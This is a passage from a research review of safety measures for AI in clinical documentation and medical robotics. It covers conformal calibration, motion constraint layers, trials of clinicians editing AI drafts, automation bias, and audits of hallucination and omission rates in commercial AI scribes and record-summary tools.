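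For the unanimous votes on MedQA, the system considered both whether the answer stayed the same when the model was given contrary documents and whether the eight explanations supported one another. With a target error rate of 15%, it answered about 55% of these questions and was wrong on 9.0% of those it answered. This is a modest improvement, since the unanimous votes were wrong only 13.4% of the time and a system that answered all of them would already have met the target. When the researchers lowered the target to 10% and used more past questions, the system could answer only 22%.

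These results come from tests of 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions. A newer model would probably answer more questions at the same error rate. It is unknown whether the signals work for open-ended questions from doctors.

### When conditions change

The ranking argument fails if new cases differ from the past ones. For example, a robotics group might set KnowNo's cut-off at 25% in a test kitchen and then move the robot to a hospital pharmacy, where many boxes look alike. If the model's confidence in the correct action falls below 25% in three out of ten situations there, the list will omit the correct action 30% of the time, although the stated target is still 10%. The staff would find this out only by labelling new cases from the pharmacy and repeating the calculation.

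Medical questions have the same problem. Unanimous votes were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA but 17.7% on another medical benchmark. When Wang, Wang and Yang combined past questions from both, they could not find a cut-off that met any of their targets. They recommend that each hospital calibrate the system on its own cases and recalibrate when its mix of patients changes. Changing the model also alters the confidence scores, so hospitals would need to recalibrate after a supplier's update too.

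A supplier can also make KnowNo harder to use by limiting which probabilities a model's interface returns. The method needs a probability for each of its five options, but in Pawar and colleagues' tests, the GPT-5.4 interface returned a probability for only one candidate token at each position.

### Detecting failure while a robot moves

A VLA does not write out a list of possible actions, so KnowNo's method does not apply to it directly. Detectors such as SAFE (2025) use the numbers that the VLA's layers compute while producing a movement. The developer trains a small additional model on these numbers from successful and failed rollouts. This model produces a failure score while the robot works.

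Conformal prediction can set the alarm level here too. If a developer records the highest score in each of 99 successful rollouts and uses the 90th smallest as the alarm level, at most about 10% of later successful rollouts will trigger a false alarm under the same conditions. This limit doesn't cover missed failures, which the developer has to measure separately.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 rollouts, and a detector catches 80% of the failures but also stops 10% of the successes. The detector will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A hospital might accept this if a false alarm takes a few seconds to clear, but not if a nurse has to walk across the ward each time.

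The detection rate also depends on when the alarm has to sound. If the robot starts to tilt an open cup after four seconds and the alarm sounds after six, the detector has identified the failure but not prevented the spill. A hardware test should therefore report both the total number of alarms and the number that came early enough for the robot to stop safely.

### Limiting the robot's motion

A constraint layer changes movement commands that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle, but it does not predict whether the task will fail. VLSA (2025) adds such a layer to a vision-language-action (VLA) model without retraining the model.

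Layers of this kind often use a control barrier function. Let h be the distance from the gripper to an obstacle, minus a safety margin. The layer requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ sets how cautious the robot is. If γ is 2 per second and the gripper is 10 cm outside the margin, it may approach at up to 20 cm per second. At 2 cm the limit falls to 4 cm per second, and at the margin the gripper may not move any closer. If the VLA commands a faster approach, the layer substitutes the closest command that obeys the rule. The gripper might slow its forward motion, for example, while continuing to move sideways.

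Another option is to have the model revise the unsafe movement. In a driving system called Agent-Driver, software checks the planned path for collisions, and if it finds one, the language model revises the path. Chakraborty and colleagues report in their survey that a short study of this system found no invalid outputs after revision. Revision takes longer than correcting the command directly because the model has to run again.

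The mathematical guarantee of a constraint layer holds only if the robot knows where the obstacle is and can carry out the corrected command. If a patient's hand moves at one metre per second and the position estimate is 0.2 seconds old, the hand may be 20 cm from its estimated position. A larger safety margin would help, but it might also cause another kind of false alarm, in which the layer blocks contact that the task requires, such as when the robot hands the patient a cup.

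Motion limits also don't detect whether the robot is doing the right task. Suppose a robot sent to fetch saline picks up a similar vial of potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if injected quickly. The vial may have the same size, weight and position on the shelf, and the robot can carry it to the nurse within every distance and speed limit and without touching anything else. The layer that enforces these limits receives no information about the drug's name, the patient or the order, so it has no basis for stopping the robot. A failure detector might miss the mistake too, because a smooth delivery of the wrong vial could produce much the same internal signals as a correct one.

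### Fixed rules for doses and allergies

Clinical software can check the drug and dose, which the motion limit cannot. A barcode scanner can compare the vial in the gripper with the patient's order before the robot leaves the pharmacy. The software can also block a dose above a fixed maximum or warn about a drug on the patient's allergy list. These rules always give the same result for the same data, take a fraction of a second, and do not depend on the model's confidence.

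A rule covers only the mistakes its designers had in mind. A program that enforces a daily limit of 4 grams of paracetamol for adults will stop a tenfold error that turns 1 gram into 10, but it will accept 1 gram for the wrong patient. It may also accept an ordinary adult dose for someone with liver disease, unless another rule accounts for the disease. Stricter limits catch more errors, but they also stop more orders that specialists placed deliberately.

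Rules also give wrong results when the record is wrong, as when the AI scribe listed the sister's penicillin allergy as the patient's. If the scribe instead omits a real allergy, the rule will allow the drug. Both errors occur because the rule compares the order with the allergy list but does not check whether the list is right. A hospital that uses AI to write its records therefore needs to check new entries before its dose and allergy rules use them.

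## Trials of clinicians who review AI drafts

Hospitals usually treat AI-written notes as drafts for a clinician to read, correct and sign, so the safety of the record depends heavily on that review. Some researchers have tested the review by comparing drafts with the signed versions. Others have deliberately given doctors wrong advice and measured how often the doctors followed it.

### Invented statements and misread abbreviations

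A trial posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026 compared drafts of discharge documents with the final versions in a paediatric emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers randomised 153 children being discharged. Staff assembled one group's documents from standard templates, and an open-weight model drafted the other group's. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

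Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). These are small numbers, but the 95% intervals (about 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%) do not overlap.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation is probably harder to notice because it refers to something that is in the notes. For example, "d/c" can mean "discontinue" or "discharge". If a doctor writes "d/c amoxicillin" to stop the drug, and the model writes "discharged on amoxicillin", the sentence looks normal in a discharge summary. The doctor would have to remember the plan or check the original note to see the mistake.

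None of the discrepancies in the final records was rated as seriously consequential, and families in both groups understood the documents equally well. However, with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%.

### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health in New York. Each admission had two summaries of the hospital stay, one by the patient's clinicians and one by a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the summaries without being told whether clinicians or the tool had written them. They had 10 minutes to read a patient's record and 3 minutes to improve each summary.

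The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text on average and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Eight senior doctors then made 200 comparisons between the edited versions. They rated the AI versions as more complete, but in 52 comparisons they judged that the clinician's version had fewer "confabulations", the study's term for hallucinations and other erroneous entries. The AI version had fewer in 19 comparisons, and the doctors saw no difference in 129. Most of the differences in the clinicians' favour were slight.

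Small and colleagues conclude from the lighter editing that the AI drafts were of higher quality. The residents may instead have left errors in the drafts because fluent text looked finished. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the senior doctors rated only the edited versions and so could not tell how many errors the residents had removed. Small and colleagues did not assess whether the remaining errors could harm patients, and they acknowledge that the 3-minute limit may have let more errors through.

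Some of the errors were in the order of events. The models could not read a whole record at once, so the tool gave them summaries of summaries. Newer models can read much longer records, which should reduce this problem.

### Emergency discharge notes in Korea

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) also reports ratings of the AI drafts before anyone had edited them. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other doctors scored all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

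| | Written by the doctor | Unedited AI draft | AI draft edited by the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The drop in correctness may not be real, because the raters often disagreed about correctness and may have recognised the unedited drafts, each of which they saw six times. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each draft, the difference was no longer significant. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that review made the average draft more accurate.

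The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, although the doctors had already seen each case before editing the draft. A small randomised trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, avoided this problem by assigning doctors either to edit drafts or to write from scratch. The 17 who finished showed no clear time saving. Editing a discharge summary took an estimated 59 seconds less than writing one, but the 95% interval ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. Referral letters took longer with the AI.

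Song and colleagues also looked for errors in the 50 drafts and found one hallucination, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced doctor left it in. One error is too few to estimate a detection rate.

Six drafts had omissions. The doctors' own notes left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. This is weak evidence, because busy doctors can also forget important things. The researchers did not report whether the doctors restored the missing items when editing the drafts.

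*For the record*, a review, points out that omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that is not on the page. It also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech-recognition software. But in simulations the paper covers, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

### Two AI scribes in ordinary clinics

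*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no AI scribe for two months. Doctors who were given a scribe used it in about a third of visits. The table shows the changes compared with usual care, with 95% intervals.

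| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Burnout and work environment (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.8 (+1.3 to +4.4) | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

The time saving was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors using the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so Nabla's advantage was about 23 seconds.

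The improvements in burnout are less certain because they come from surveys of doctors who knew whether they had a scribe. Consultant360 reports that in a second randomised trial, with 66 practitioners, scribes saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day and reduced exhaustion. But a meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, found that results vary enough between settings that another hospital might see no improvement in burnout.

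Doctors in the Los Angeles trial said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. They reported one mild safety event. The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns. A wrong pronoun may be trivial, but it could also attribute a sister's penicillin allergy to the patient.

These reports show that doctors can notice omissions, at least when they have just spoken to the patient. The reports cannot show how many errors the doctors missed. A careless reviewer would report fewer inaccuracies than a careful one reading the same drafts.

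### Why the number of edits does not measure safety

Edit distance is a common measure in studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Small and colleagues used a version of it at NYU Langone:

share edited = fewest single-character changes that turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text.

Correcting "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a 2,000-character summary changes one character, or 0.05% of the text, but could prevent serious harm. Rewording a clumsy but accurate paragraph might change 15% of the text without making the summary any safer.

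A low edit rate can mean that the drafts were good or that reviewers barely read them, while a high one can mean that the drafts were dangerous or that reviewers preferred a different style. Although doctors in the paediatric trial edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%), which suggests careful review, 20 of the 44 errors in the two categories above survived, 16 of them wrong abbreviations.

Yesil recommends comparing the unedited output with the final record to find the errors that remain. A hospital should do this separately for each kind of error, because an overall figure could hide a kind that doctors often miss. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 invented statements and 100 wrong abbreviations. At the detection rates in the paediatric trial, about 91 of these errors would reach the signed notes. If a new model halved the invented statements but got just as many abbreviations wrong as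 before, the drafts would contain 25% fewer errors. The signed notes would contain about 82 errors, only 10% fewer, because doctors were already removing most of the invented statements.

The comparison should also count errors that reviewers introduce, and include notes that doctors write without AI.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers measure it by knowingly giving people wrong advice.

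*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this kind. A registry entry, Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists 44 participants, who had to be registered doctors in Pakistan trained to use ChatGPT or a similar model. Each worked through six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

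Doctors whose AI suggestions were all correct averaged 84.9% diagnostic accuracy, and those whose suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the second group's accuracy was about 23 percentage points lower on the cases with errors. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI did not fully protect these doctors from its errors. Because both groups had AI suggestions, the trial does not show how the doctors would have done without any.

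The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment that did make that comparison, a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Experience helps radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, but even very experienced ones make many more errors when the suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

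The suggestions in that study were categories, not text from a language model, and wrong ones were probably far more common than they would be in a product hospitals would buy. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Frequent errors might put readers on guard, whereas readers could trust a scribe that has been right for months more than they would trust a tool after ten correct suggestions.

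Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. Telling doctors to distrust everything the AI writes would therefore waste much of its value.

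### Explanations and links to sources

Having the model explain its advice does not reliably help reviewers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A language model can write a convincing justification for a mistake. In a trial that Yesil (2026) describes in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, well-structured prose persuaded acute-care doctors to act on fabricated research abstracts.

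Links to sources seem more promising because they let the doctor check a statement against something the model did not write. The same review found that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so making verification easier should help. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review).

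The hospital added these links after the study of 100 admissions, so that study does not show whether they help residents catch more errors. A link helps only if the doctor opens it and reads the note, and it might even make an unsupported statement look more trustworthy. A good test would give the same faulty drafts to doctors with and without links, and measure how many errors they caught and how long they took.

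### Letting the clinician decide first

Another option is for the clinician to assess the patient first and the AI to comment afterwards. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined such a tool in African primary care. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of 1,469 visits, made minor changes in 24% and major ones in 13%. In one case the AI flagged that a child with a cough and abdominal pain also had a long history of soiling. The clinician then examined the child again, diagnosed a bowel problem and started treatment.

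These percentages have the same weakness as edit counts, because a clinician might replace a correct decision with a wrong one. A cluster-randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used a better measure for the most urgent alerts. Researchers recorded the quality of the AI's advice and whether the clinician followed it, and experts judged whether the clinician's choice was justified. This distinguishes clinicians who rightly ignore bad advice from those who wrongly ignore good advice. Clinicians with the AI had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis than those without it.

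The drawback is that the clinician still has to do the initial work. A hospital that bought an AI scribe to save time would lose much of the benefit if doctors had to write their own notes first.

### People who supervise robots

The trials above tested clinicians, who can reread a draft before they sign it, but a person supervising a robot has to recognise a dangerous movement as it happens. If a robot arm moves at 20 cm per second and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the arm travels 30 cm in that time.

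Counting an operator's interventions, like counting a doctor's edits, leaves out the errors that the person missed. The safety stops in Arkhangelskiy's benchmark cover only the movements that an operator judged dangerous. To measure the misses, researchers could insert faulty movements into a simulation and record how many the operator stops in time. They could also record how often the operator stops a safe movement.

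## Audits of AI-written notes and record summaries

To audit a scribe or summary tool, researchers compare its output, before a clinician corrects it, with the original conversation or record. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such research, hallucination rates in medical summarisation range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because some tools are better than others and partly because auditors count differently. Some calculate rates per sentence and others per note, and they disagree about how serious a mistake must be before it counts.

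### Three commercial scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Of these, 57 were between British primary-care clinicians and actors playing patients, 45 were American outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40, mostly to include details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation from transcripts, each in a different format, while Scribes B and C each produced one from replayed audio. The researchers collected 565 notes in total.

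AI models did most of the auditing. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each one, and GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings, which represent about 265 distinct errors because different searches often found the same mistake.

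At least one of the 618 findings appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The researchers' own scripts did not inflate this figure, since without them it would be about 37%. The five largest groups of findings were:

- **Allergies and medication (111 findings).** In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
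- **Invented names and sexes (93).** Scribe C called a patient whose name was inaudible "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy.
- **Missing diagnoses (53).** Scribe A left out diagnoses that the clinician had told the patient.
- **Invented dates (44).** Scribes B and C turned phrases such as "yesterday" into calendar dates.
- **Examinations that never happened (42).** In ten telephone consultations, Scribes B and C recorded what patients had described as the findings of a physical examination. During one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but Scribe C still described the patient's rash under that heading.

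Fox and colleagues do not know how many of the other consultations were by telephone, so they cannot say how often scribes record examinations that did not happen.

Some errors would be hard to catch by searching the transcript for matching words, because the transcript can include a treatment that the clinician proposed and then dropped. One clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately replaced it with a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the splint as treatment given.

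The scribes had no patient records, which in a hospital might supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%. The rates were 21.3% for scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but this is not a fair ranking because A received text instead of audio. Fox works at Composo, which evaluates AI systems and could benefit from demand for audits, though it makes none of the three scribes.

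### The same errors under two instructions

Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI reviewers had accepted. They judged 32 of 33 accepted findings to be genuine errors, but also all 13 rejected ones. The clinicians may have applied a looser standard than the AI reviewers, or tended to agree with any finding presented to them as a possible error.

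Fox and colleagues reviewed about a fifth of the notes again to measure how much the standard matters. These 115 notes contained 1,295 possible errors. The strict instruction had been to reject a possible error if reviewers could reasonably defend doing so. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

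| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The model, notes and transcripts were the same in the first and last rows, so changing the instruction alone raised the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. The difference was especially large for text under the wrong heading, which the strict panel confirmed as an error in 4.3% of cases and the lenient reviewer in 88.5%. A strict standard makes sense for deciding whether a product is dangerous, and a lenient one for estimating how much correction its notes need.

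The two instructions are close to opposite extremes, so the standards of ordinary auditors probably differ less. Claude Opus 5 had also proposed the errors itself, which may have made it more likely to confirm them when the instruction allowed. But Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found a similar effect. The share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported.

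The standard also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three earlier studies with human reviewers, but 23.1% of those in the census. The AI panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications and 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm or rule out most suspected fabrications by reading the transcript, but has to judge what belongs in the note to decide whether something was omitted.

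The panel also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, which explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined. For example, if a scribe mentioned a penicillin allergy in the patient's history but left it off the allergy list, the panel would find no omission, even though prescribing software that reads only the list would miss the allergy.

A hospital choosing between scribes should therefore test them on the same consultations, with the same reviewers and instructions. It would also need enough notes to detect a difference between them. The sample of 115 gave an interval of 20.5% to 36.6% for the share of notes with a failure, which is too wide to distinguish two products whose failure rates differ by ten percentage points.

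### From sentences to notes

The lowest rate in the published range, 1.47%, comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They took most of their transcripts from the same set of British mock consultations that Fox and colleagues used. In 18 experiments, mostly with different prompts and workflows for GPT-4, they collected 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 sentences.

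The notes averaged about 29 sentences. If every sentence has the same chance of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent of one another, the share of notes with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35.

A hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence can mean that about 35% of notes contain at least one hallucination. If each note had 60 sentences, about 59% would.

The independence assumption probably makes these estimates too high, because errors tend to cluster. One experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes. Calculating that experiment's rate separately lowers the overall estimate from 35% to about 31%. If every affected note had two hallucinated sentences, only about 21% of notes would be affected.

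Omission rates have to be calculated from the transcript because a missing fact has no sentence in the note. Asgari and colleagues counted 1,712 omitted sentences among 49,590 in the transcripts, or 3.45%. This is a little more than twice the hallucination rate, but the difference per note was larger because the transcripts were much longer than the notes. On average, each note had 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one. The doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Each note therefore had an average of about 0.19 major hallucinations and 0.64 major omissions.

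The 1.47% combines results from 18 experiments, including some with prompts the researchers rejected and one that examined notes written by clinicians, so it is not the error rate of any product. One of the best prompts produced three hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. The researchers developed it on the same consultations they used to test it, so it might do worse on new ones. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells an AI scribe.

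### Doctors who rate their own drafts

Doctors who were at the consultation can judge a draft note without a transcript. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, used this approach at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own drafts.

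They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had misreported something from the conversation or attributed it to the wrong person. In all, 32% of the drafts lost marks for at least one problem. In 19 drafts (5.3%), doctors judged that an error would pose a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. One of these drafts wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the 5.3% rate applied to all 7,545 notes, about 400 would have contained an error that serious before review.

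The two audits may have found different things, even though the 32% is close to the census's 31.3%. Doctors at Davis typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, so they may have forgotten details that a transcript would have shown. They also counted an omission whenever the draft lacked something they would have written themselves, and doctors differ in what they would write. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, which is also close to the Davis figure despite the different methods.

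The volunteers may not have been typical. They were early users of the technology, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the researchers had requested. The doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, though some of those drafts may have needed no changes.

### Invented speech in transcripts

An AI scribe first transcribes the consultation, and some errors begin there. The best-known evidence is *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 paper by Koenecke and colleagues that tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they described violence. These inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, including some people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs language use.

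OpenAI has since released newer speech models, so the 1% figure should not be applied to current scribes. The aspirin allergy and the patient called "Gemzar" show that products in 2026 could still fill gaps in unclear audio with invented details. Fox and colleagues could not tell whether the speech recogniser or the language model was responsible. Scribe A, which received text, had the lowest failure rate, but it still invented patients' sexes and left out diagnoses. Accurate transcripts would therefore remove only some errors.

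### Summaries of patients' records

Tools that summarise records may have to select from a very large number of notes, although they have no speech to transcribe. In a 2026 medRxiv preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic's IP Insights, a summary tool built into the record software at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an AI detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. That is an average of about 7 flagged facts out of 60 per summary.

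A flagged fact may be true. Physicians checked five summaries containing 295 facts and agreed with the detector on 96.95% of the facts, disagreeing on nine. If all nine were false alarms, and false alarms were equally common in the other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be about 9%. Five summaries are too few to establish this, and the detector may also have missed errors.

The tool's output also varied when the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time. The wording was identical in 32.7% of pairs and the meaning in 37.9%, so when the wording changed, the meaning nearly always changed too. The test for identical meaning is strict, because a single different fact breaks the match. If each fact in a 60-fact summary had an independent 1.6% chance of changing, only 38% of pairs would have the same meaning. Some differences could also have a legitimate cause, such as a new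 note in the record.

On average, the tool used 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other heavily, so it did not necessarily miss 94% of the information, but it could not report a fact that appeared only in a note it had not read. Nearly half of the clinicians surveyed (45.9%) were comfortable relying on the output with little verification. This seems more like too much trust in a tool with about seven flagged facts per summary, though Yesil Science presents it as scepticism.

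Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, a tool that gives a language model access to a patient's whole record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) analysed 719 summaries that staff requested between September and December 2025. The average summary had 0.73 statements that the record did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it. The team calls only the unsupported statements hallucinations, but the definition most researchers use also covers contradictions, which brings the average to 2.33 per summary.

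Half of the summaries had at most one such error. If the errors, which averaged 2.33 per summary, were spread at random, only about 32% of summaries would have one or none. The errors were therefore concentrated in some summaries, perhaps the longer ones or those for patients with complicated records. An earlier manual review found that the tool often confused the order of events, numerical results or who had done something.

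The team that built ChatEHR also evaluated it, with an automatic method adapted from VeriFact. In the small test at Duke, most of a similar checker's warnings were false alarms, so the Stanford count may be too high. The summaries and checkers at Stanford and Mount Sinai were different, so Stanford's lower count (2.33 flagged facts, compared with about seven at Mount Sinai) does not prove that ChatEHR is more accurate.

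Omissions were more prominent in doctors' own comments. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians to try an earlier Epic tool at the University of California, San Diego. Their comments on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other errors 5 times. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate, although a heart specialist had recorded it as severe. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 limited to 8,192 tokens, including its output, and in one case it had room for only two notes.

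Stanford tested MedAgentBrief, which drafts discharge summaries overnight. According to the medical information service epocrates, missing information was the most common problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and invented content (2%). Many of the missing items were unavailable to the model because they concerned events after the draft was complete or laboratory data stored outside the notes. A better model would not fix these omissions, but a new draft just before discharge might. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the errors as rare, which fits the invented content better than the omissions.

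The percentage of summaries with at least one error can be high even when most errors are minor. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant information, but the average score for potential harm was only 0.57 out of 7. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases.

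The table converts several published results to an average number of errors per note or summary.

| Source | Who or what judged the errors | Published result | Average per note or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Doctors with transcripts | Hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences | 0.42 |
| Taylor and colleagues | The doctor who saw the patient | Hallucinations in 11.5% of notes | At least 0.12 |
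| Williams and colleagues | Reviewers with emergency records | Hallucinations in 42% of summaries | At least 0.42 |
| Fox and colleagues | AI panel with a strict instruction | Any failure in 31.3% of notes | About 0.47, including omissions |
| Shah and colleagues | AI checker | 2.33 unsupported or contradicted claims | 2.33 |
| Yesil Science, on Mount Sinai | AI detector | 11.79% of facts flagged | About 7.1 |

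The conversion changes how the studies rank. Asgari and colleagues published the lowest percentage, but after conversion their average is more than three times the minimum for the Davis drafts. The figures in the last column are still not directly comparable, because the notes differ in length and the judges applied different standards.

### Notes that doctors write alone

Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, so an AI error rate is more useful when compared with a rate for doctors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note.

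Direct comparisons differ on whether AI or clinicians make more errors. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), reviewers gave the top mark for correctness in 91% of ratings of physicians' notes and 65% of ratings of AI notes. The NYU Langone comparison by Small and colleagues also favoured clinicians on errors. But in *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), language models adapted to the task hallucinated less often than human experts. Asgari and colleagues likewise found that clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's, though fewer omissions.

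Part of the disagreement may come from what the human writers knew. The clinicians in Asgari and colleagues' experiment wrote from transcripts, as GPT-4 did. A doctor who has seen the patient can add a true observation that nobody said aloud, such as a limp. An auditor who has only the transcript would count it as a hallucination, inflating the doctor's error rate. A fair comparison would use a video of the consultation or ask the doctor about each unsupported statement. Fox and colleagues had no doctors' notes, so their census does not show whether the three scribes made more errors than doctors would have.

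## Incident reports, surveys and regulatory requirements

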